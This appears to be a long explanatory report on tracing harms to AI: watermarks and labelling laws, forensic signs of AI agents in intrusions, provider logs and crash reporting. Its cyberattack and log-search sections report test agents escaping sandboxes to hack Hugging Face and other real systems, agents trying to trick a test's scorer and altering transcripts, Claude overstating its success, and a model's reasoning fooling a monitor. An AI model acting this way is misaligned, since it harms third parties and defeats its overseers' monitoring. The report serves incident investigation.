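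The strongest evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as marked. Sonnet 5 now showed a tilt much like Fable's, though it had shown no clear tilt in September. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also newly listed, still showed none, even though Desyatirikov used the default settings. The marks in Fable and Sonnet are very probably real, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of queries, and the method can't determine whether a particular letter carries a mark.

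Even a provider's own watermark test identifies only the provider. Anthropic says that its watermark contains no information about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and that no outside experiment could rule this out. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, an investigator with a positive result still has to ask the provider for records of who requested the text.

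No single test detects every provider's watermark, because each provider uses its own keys. Someone trying to trace an anonymous letter has to ask one company after another, and the risk of a false positive grows with each test. Ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag nearly 10% of human-written letters.

Watermarking mostly doesn't work for open-weight models. The program that draws the tokens normally adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Researchers have instead trained watermarks into the model's weights, but further training can gradually remove them. Desyatirikov also cites work in which a model learned a watermark by training on watermarked text, so an open-weight model could in principle pick up a trace of another company's watermark and have its output wrongly attributed to that company.

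### Labelling laws

Most of this marking is recent because EU law now requires it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

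The transition period has just ended, and it is not yet clear how strictly authorities will enforce the rule. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to Ropes & Gray, the EU's AI Office handles certain cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it.

A voluntary code of practice, finalised in June 2026, sets out how to comply, and about 190 organisations have signed it. According to Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. The code accepts watermarking as one technique and commits signatories to providing detection, but Nemecek and colleagues criticise it for not specifying a shared interface or an independent audit.

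Very short texts are a particular gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the threshold for them was set at 200 tokens, according to Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting. This makes technical sense because marks work poorly at that length, but a fraudulent text message or a fake review is usually shorter than 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens.

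The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the duty also applies to AI systems rather than to models themselves. A company that builds a writing app on an open-weight model has to mark the app's output, but the provider's duty doesn't apply to somebody who downloads the same model for private use, because they aren't offering a system to anyone.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from January to August 2026. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden data with the provider's name, the system and version, and the time of creation, and must offer the public a free tool to read it. This data is more useful to an investigator than a mark showing only that the content is AI-generated, because the version and time narrow down which logs to request.

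The amendment also addresses the weakness found in the platform tests. From January 2027, large online platforms in California must show users the provenance data they find in a file, and must not knowingly strip it. Sites that host generative systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures. If California enforces this, open-weight image generators will come with marking turned on, though users will still be able to turn it off.

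### Harms that contain no generated content

All these methods look for content that a model generated. In many cases where AI is hardest to see, none of the system's output reached the person it harmed. Rotterdam's welfare model produced only scores, which contain no text that could carry a watermark, and the people it picked would have received only an ordinary notice of an investigation. A marketplace that pushes a rival's products down its search results likewise sends the rival no generated content to check.

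A mark can even mislead in such cases. If an official decides to stop somebody's benefit and uses Claude to draft the letter, the letter may carry a watermark, and a claimant who found it would wrongly conclude that AI made the decision. If a risk-scoring model picked the claim and the official typed the letter, the claimant would find no watermark and wrongly conclude that AI played no part in the harm.

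Claimants like Osamor's constituents need the agency to disclose how it chose them, and the law has moved more slowly on this than on marking. The amendment that gave providers four more months for marking also postponed the rules for the AI Act's main list of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. Claimants' right to an explanation under Article 86 will probably be of little use before then.

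Watermarks also can't trace harm from advice that a person reads and acts on, because the marked text stays in the chat. A doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong answer, for example, writes the prescription in a few words of their own. A watermark could have helped in the Deloitte case, because testing longer passages might have shown which ones the model had written. A single invented reference, at a few dozen tokens, would have been too short to test.

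An AI agent that breaks into a computer network generates text in the form of commands and code. But commands are short and leave little choice of wording, and victims often recover only fragments of them. A watermark is therefore unlikely to reveal the agent, so investigators have to look at the speed, order and content of its actions.

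## Investigating a cyberattack for the work of AI agents

The victim of a break-in usually has logs from its own computers, which list the commands that ran, when they ran, and the address and account they came from. An investigator has to infer from these commands whether a person, a fixed script or an AI agent issued them. Working out which model an agent used and who ran the agent is harder, and usually takes help from the model's provider.

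### Speed and volume

Agents can work faster than people and don't need rest. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free hacking program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that some of the intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

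High speed can rule out a person typing each command, but not a script. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages about 150 an hour over the whole period, and an ordinary scanning script can make that many attempts in a second.

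A better sign is how the intruder responds to failure. A fixed script works through the same list regardless of the results, while an agent can read an error message and choose its next attempt accordingly. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that Hugging Face was struck by how quickly new attempts replaced them. A skilled person also adapts, but can't do so for days along many paths at once. The individual techniques are much less informative. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attack was new in the operator's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes".

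Unusual behaviour can also help investigators identify an AI agent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever the intruder sent the cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That is strange for a vandal or an extortionist. It fits an agent trying to finish some other task, though a cautious human security tester might do the same.

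### Short-lived machines

Hugging Face saw the attacker's actions come from many sandboxes, which are isolated, temporary computers. AI companies often give each agent a computer like this. But criminals also rent cloud machines by the hour, so the pattern is weak evidence of AI agents unless the behaviour looks like an agent's too.

The addresses in a victim's logs may also belong to somebody who had no part in the attack. The intruder at Hugging Face operated from a program that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Early coverage described this as access to Modal's own systems, and Hugging Face then amended its account to clarify that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. An investigator who stopped at the first address would have blamed Modal or its customer.

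### The style of code

If an intruder leaves a program behind, its style may suggest that a language model wrote it. In April 2024 the security firm Proofpoint described a script used by the criminal group TA547, which had a grammatical and unusually specific comment above each component. Chatbots comment code this way, which criminals writing malware seldom do. Proofpoint said the group might have copied the script from somebody else who had used AI.

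Tidy comments in a script are weak evidence that AI agents carried out an attack. So many programmers now use AI that a model may have written the script even if people planned the attack and ran every step. The comments are also easy to delete, and someone who wanted to make an attack look automated could add them.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malicious programs send requests to a language model while they run. Such requests are much stronger evidence than style, because the program has to contain the instructions for the model and a way to reach it. If the program contacts a provider's service, it may also contain an access key that the provider can match to an account.

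The same is true of a harness, such as ARTEX, which is software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 freely available harnesses for attacking computers, and 26 groups have used 14 of them in real attacks. Recognising a harness shows that the attacker probably used AI, but it doesn't identify the attacker, because anyone can download the software. It may not identify the model either, because many harnesses can work with several.

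PromptLock is an example of malware that certainly used AI but had not harmed anyone. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its attack scripts as it ran, so OpenAI would have had no record of the requests.

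ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program looked like a test or unfinished work. Many news reports still presented it as a new criminal weapon. Within days, researchers at New York University said it was theirs. They had built it as a prototype for a paper and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it.

ESET was right about what PromptLock did but wrongly assumed that criminals had made it. The code could not have shown whether they had. An investigator would have needed to find a victim before counting PromptLock as a cyberattack.

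### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, and it gives an idea of how strong the evidence usually is. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023.

| Grade | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, with evidence | 146 |
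| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own boast | 33 |

The site puts the TA547 script in the "strong" group. The site's "confirmed" grade doesn't require a direct record of AI use, since it also covers cases where victims inferred it from forensic traces. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified as "confirmed" on the day Hugging Face announced it, when the company had no record of any model at work.

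Confirming that an attacker used AI is also easier than naming the model. Reports named the model in 119 of the 289 cases (41%). Even if AI use was confirmed in all 119, at least 27 other confirmed cases have no named model. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the attacks (20%). Another 201 had one publisher, and the site's only source for the remaining 31 was an incident database. For most entries, then, readers rely on one organisation, often a company that sells security products or AI.

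The total includes 197 cases in which AI only assisted a person, for instance by cloning an executive's voice for a phone call. The site classes another 67 attacks as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own. Of those 92 cases, none are from 2024, 13 are from 2025 and 79 are from 2026. Some of that rise may come from investigators looking harder for agents, since the site lists only attacks that someone has written up.

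Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and technology, says he built the site over a few weeks. It doesn't belong to a government or a research institute. In his newsletter of 18 November, he put the number of attacks at 286, three fewer than the site's count dated the day before. He expects that the site has missed some cases and got others wrong, and he invites corrections. The site gives sources for each entry, so it is a good way to find reports, but an investigator should read those reports and grade the evidence again.

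### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company's staff had used AI models to rebuild the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and list the passwords and keys involved. They first tried commercial models, which refused to process real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own computers. They finished in hours, and Hugging Face said the work would usually take days.

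From these traces, the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, and it thought the system was built on a harness for security research. Both conclusions were essentially right. The disclosure is the best guide to what a victim can find out by itself, because OpenAI contributed to the fuller account that Hugging Face published on 27 July.

Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested it could be a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open-weight model with no such rules. But most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was running in its own tests with reduced safeguards. Comparing the agents' style with that of public models would not have identified the research model, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its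 output.

The disclosure also did not address the possibility that an AI company's own tests might be the source. Investigators now have good reason to consider it, because Anthropic has disclosed four breaches of real systems by Claude during tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

### Signals that OpenAI did not connect

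OpenAI had seen its agents behave in similar ways for weeks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and advised that the run could continue.

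On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages. The responders took the server offline, revoked credentials and restricted what agents could request. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

None of these signals could have identified Hugging Face as a victim, because the attack had not happened yet. But by 16 July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents had broken into an internal server, reached the internet and exchanged messages. Hugging Face had also just described a swarm of agents that appeared to be using a security-research harness. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

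Part of the explanation is that the evidence was scattered. The managers responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered. An alert about hacking was probably also less alarming during a hacking test, when an agent that attacks software is doing roughly what its operators expect. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

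The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. These attacks had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected the two. If the agents had not attacked the company's own systems that day, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible for the intrusion.

### The three matches of 20 July

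While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders examined a storage service account where agents had been keeping files. The account belonged to an outside user whose login details had leaked. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing a conference talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because the intruder had used them.

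The first match was two of these credentials, which Hugging Face had replaced during its own response. A credential is a long random string, so two investigations can't arrive at the same one by chance. But some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, and two unrelated intruders could have found the same leak. The match is fairly weak evidence of a single incident if the two credentials were leaked ones, and much stronger evidence if they came from inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says only that the match made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

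The second match was a hostname, the network name of a particular computer. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve that server, so this match pointed to OpenAI in particular. An attacker could have planted the name to frame OpenAI, but would first have had to learn it.

The third match was the storage account, which Hugging Face had also found in its evidence. The account's login details had leaked, so someone else could have used it. But a storage service has many accounts, and two unrelated attackers would rarely choose the same one in the same week.

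Together the matches are far more convincing than any one of them. If they are independent, the odds that the two incidents are the same are

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

where each L is how many times more likely a match is if the incidents are the same than if they are unrelated. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% chance that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and each match is 50 times more likely if they were. One match raises the chance to about 34%, two to 96% and three to 99.9%.

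The matches on the credentials and the storage account were not fully independent, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account. Another intruder with access to it could have taken them. Counting the two matches as one would be safer, and gives 96% in this example. That is enough to justify stopping the tests, as OpenAI did, and searching the agents' own records for confirmation.

### What the provider's records added

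OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Its records contained facts that no victim's log could, including which model did what. Agents using the unreleased research model carried out the main chain of the attack, while a few using GPT-5.6 Sol played smaller parts. Together, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's account of which models were involved changed over time. Its first statement said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that these were two of a combination of models. The later technical report says two models were involved. A provider's early statement is therefore better evidence that its system was involved than of which versions were.

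Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, on terms agreed with the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face had correctly described a swarm, but could not tell from its logs how many agents were in it or how they had divided the work.

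The records also clarified the motive. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the ExploitGym test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face's evidence had suggested that they were looking for the test's answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them.

These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data left out a small fraction of the activity, and agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Hugging Face's logs contain less detail but are valuable because they come from another company and can be compared with the transcripts.

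### Tracing agents from public records

Outsiders can sometimes connect an attack to a provider without logs from the provider or the victim. The agents in the July attack moved data through many public websites, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs parts of the attack from what they left there.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from AI agents using urlquery.net, a service that opens web pages on a user's behalf and publishes a record of each visit. The requests included attempts in May and June to hack a university library in New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. None seems to have succeeded. The agents had apparently been trying to look up ordinary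 data and turned to hacking when they couldn't get it.

The researchers attributed two of the three attempts, those on Data USA and the Australian institute, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They based this on shared targets, tactics and timing. For example, one form of the activity collapsed on the same day as the known group's activity. They did not directly link the New Mexico attempt to that group, and they were less confident about traces from November 2025, which were simpler and could have come from other agents.

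On 23 September, the day the study was published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably covers the same episode, and if so, the inference about the Australian institute was right. The method worked because there was a confirmed group to compare with. Transluce, the research organisation behind the study, keeps a list called *Incident Investigations*, which includes a later case of agents searching historical newspapers through the same service, marked "Model and operator unknown".

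### The espionage case of November 2025

Hugging Face detected the attack on it first, and the provider then identified the source. In a case reported in November 2025, the evidence came only from the provider, Anthropic. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had discovered the campaign from activity on its own service and banned the accounts involved. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

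A victim could hardly have produced that estimate, because its logs don't show which commands a person ordered and which the agent chose. Anthropic could see the requests and replies, so it had very direct evidence that the group had used Claude. The link to the Chinese state was a separate finding that depended on who was behind the accounts.

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them no way to check its claims. The report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence others could verify. Some critics also doubted that an AI model could do so much of the work.

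That doubt is less convincing now, since agents did all of it at Hugging Face eight months later. The complaint about evidence still stands. Anthropic sells the model and promotes it for cyber defence, so it had a commercial interest in how the attack was described. It also admitted that Claude's output had sometimes overstated its success, for instance with claims to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A provider that sees only an agent's side of the conversation can therefore overestimate the damage. Records from even one victim would have shown whether the stolen data was real.

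Incident databases differ in how they describe the case. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies it as an incident in which AI led directly to harm, based on press articles. In the AI Incident Database, Anthropic "reportedly" identified the campaign and the group "allegedly" used Claude. The AI Incident Database's wording is better, because the press articles repeated Anthropic's account and added no independent evidence.

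### The attack on the European Commission

Officials sometimes confirm, without giving evidence, that an attacker used AI. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and, after an initial investigation, confirmed it on 26 October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of it on 19 November, when Politico reported that the attack had disrupted staff systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days.

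The same day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," according to KSL's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, an Associated Press report. Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but would not name the tool or the attacker. He said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole, and that he knew of no ransom demand.

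The evidence for which tool the attackers used is weaker. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had found that the attackers used ARTEX. CERT-EU published a warning about ARTEX on 4 November, less than two weeks after the attack began, which fits the official's account. But the FBI was also warning about ARTEX that month, so CERT-EU could have had other reasons to write about it. Several news outlets have repeated the claim, all relying on Politico's one source.

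The Commission's statement is good evidence that the attackers used AI in some way, because its investigators had access to the affected systems. It is stronger evidence than Burnham's inference about the DWP attack eleven days later, but it doesn't establish how much the AI did. "AI-generated" suggests that an agent ran the attack, while "done with AI tools" would also cover an attack by a person who used a chatbot to look for weaknesses.

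Regnier defended the delay in disclosing the attack by saying that publicity could make defensive measures less effective. That is reasonable while an attack may still be going on, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence for AI use once the systems are secure. If the attackers did use ARTEX, they probably connected it to a commercial model, whose provider may have a log of the attack without knowing that the Commission was the target.

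## Searching the records of AI companies and manufacturers

Requests to a commercial AI model pass through computers that the provider runs or rents, so the provider can log what the user asked, what the model answered, which version answered and when. The victim usually sees only the result, so this log is often the only direct evidence of what the model did. But providers delete most logs within weeks, and they seldom know which ones relate to a harm.

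### What providers keep

Businesses mostly use AI models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. OpenAI's *Your data* says the company keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain requests, replies and results from classifiers, which are programs that look for misuse. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm. Some features also store conversations or files until the customer deletes them, so a customer may still have a record after the logs are deleted.

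Anthropic also deletes API requests and replies within 30 days, with exceptions. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven (Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*). The same limits apply to private users' flagged chats. Anthropic keeps their other chats until the users delete them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*).

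Providers keep API records longest when their software has flagged the request as suspicious. A provider may still have a request for help with an attack after a year, but after a month it has probably deleted an innocent request that produced a wrong medicine dose.

Some business customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or replies. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for these customers, so it could perhaps confirm that its software flagged something on a certain day, but not what the customer had asked.

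In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even from these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that storing their data would break privacy rules.

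Both companies then looked for a way to detect misuse without holding the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warning to the customer. OpenAI announced a similar system in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a warning, and the customer decides whether to share more.

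These systems are a sensible response to the privacy complaint, but they move the best evidence from the provider to the deployer. A bank whose access key was stolen has good reason to search its logs and share what it finds, but an insurer whose chatbot misled policyholders would hold the only copy of the conversations and have reason to delete them as soon as the law allows.

### Who can ask for the logs

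Users can usually read or download their own conversations, and in the EU they have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. But someone harmed by another person's chatbot use has no general right to see that person's chats. The police can demand them with a warrant or similar order, and a party to a lawsuit can ask the court to make the provider disclose them. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns users about such disclosure.

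A copyright case shows how hard it can be to obtain an AI company's records, even for large companies with good lawyers. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, which only OpenAI's logs could show. They asked for 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million. OpenAI argued that searching the logs was technically burdensome and threatened users' privacy. It delivered the sample in December 2025, allegedly with so many redactions that the court called it unusable, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

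Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the judge in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted conversations and hid for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. They also allege that it had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before they sued. A request for one account's chats from one day is far smaller, but the person making it has to know which account to name.

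### Anthropic's search of July 2026

Providers can also search their own records without being asked. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic checked whether Claude had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first search.

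The search began on 23 July. It quickly found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, as well as Irregular, which had built the tests. It published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Each run's transcript contains the instructions, Claude's written reasoning, its commands and the results. In six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems. It attacked the same organisation in four of these runs and a different one in each of the other two. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

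The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Claude had used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so a victim who found traces would probably have blamed an ordinary criminal. Anthropic had not noticed either until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company*, and a spokesperson declined to name the victims. Without the transcripts, nobody would have been likely to connect Claude to these break-ins.

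Anthropic had held the evidence for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers pick a share p of all runs at random, the chance that they pick at least one of n bad runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% sample, the chance is about 19% for the organisation attacked in four runs and 5% for each of the other two.

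A reviewer who opened the right transcript could still have missed the break-in. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity because hacking is the task. Most monitoring software flags the permitted attacks too. The real break-ins usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

### What the first search missed

The July search was incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the evaluation organisation. It included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out that January. This was the oldest of the four break-ins, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue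 Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Claude had gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic now counts seven runs in four incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

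Finding the known cases again is a useful but limited check, because the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like. A different kind of break-in might be harder to spot. The result also does not rule out milder incidents.

Another Anthropic test gives a reason for caution about searches by AI. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, over the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search did find this incident, so its reviewer was not misled in the same way, at least in this case.

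The written reasoning also misled Anthropic about why the break-ins had happened. In July the company said that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements. The company had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A transcript is direct evidence of what a model did, but the model's explanation is much weaker evidence of why it did it.

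Neither search covered tests run by other organisations on their own computers. OpenAI learned from the UK's AI Security Institute on 3 August that models had gone beyond the permitted targets in a test that began on 25 July. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute had also reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The searches also left out ordinary customers' use of Claude, which is a far larger body of activity.

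Anthropic chose what to search, ran the search and decided what to publish. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by late September the FBI had announced no investigation into any of the AI companies' break-ins. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That is a much stronger check than METR could make in a separate review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

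### Crash reports that the law requires

Since June 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required carmakers in the United States to report certain crashes involving driver assistance systems. These systems steer and control the speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts as involving one if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact.

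The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched itself off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before the impact. But a report establishes only that AI was involved, since the same data would also include a crash in which the driver took control 20 seconds before the impact and then ran a red light.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only sign of severity is a towed car.

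A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. In April 2024, after a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, NHTSA reported gaps in the company's crash data. A Tesla sends crash data over the mobile network, so the data arrives only if there is a signal and the antenna survives. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did not know of every Autopilot crash, even among severe ones.

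Having the data often did not settle the matter either. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which somebody had reported or suspected Autopilot use. It set aside 489 because the data was insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot had been off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Tesla also collects more data than most competitors. A carmaker whose cars send no data back learns of crashes mainly from complaints and lawsuits, so it will report fewer of them even if its system is no safer.

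In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla said the delays came from a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. A late report still gets into the statistics, but by then the car may have been repaired or scrapped.

### The recovered data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone.

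The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a file with video and sensor readings and deleted its own copy. When the police and the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's computer. The recovered data showed that the file had reached Tesla, and the company then found its copy.

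Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyer told the Post that the company had handled the data clumsily but had believed it did not have the file. Tesla also argued that the data helped its case, because the driver had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the car's speed control. It said no car at the time could have prevented the crash. In August 2025 the jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

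The recovery worked because the evidence existed in two places and the victims' side had access to one of them. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's note of where it is stored, so an expert can sometimes restore the contents. A person harmed by a wrong answer from a company's chatbot usually has no comparable evidence apart from a screenshot. The case also shows that a company can be wrong when it says it has no record, as Tesla was, even though its statement may have been sincere.

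### Where provider records end

The developer of an open-weight model has no log of its use, but records may exist elsewhere. Many people use such models through cloud companies, which may log the account and the requests. A seized computer may also contain saved conversations.

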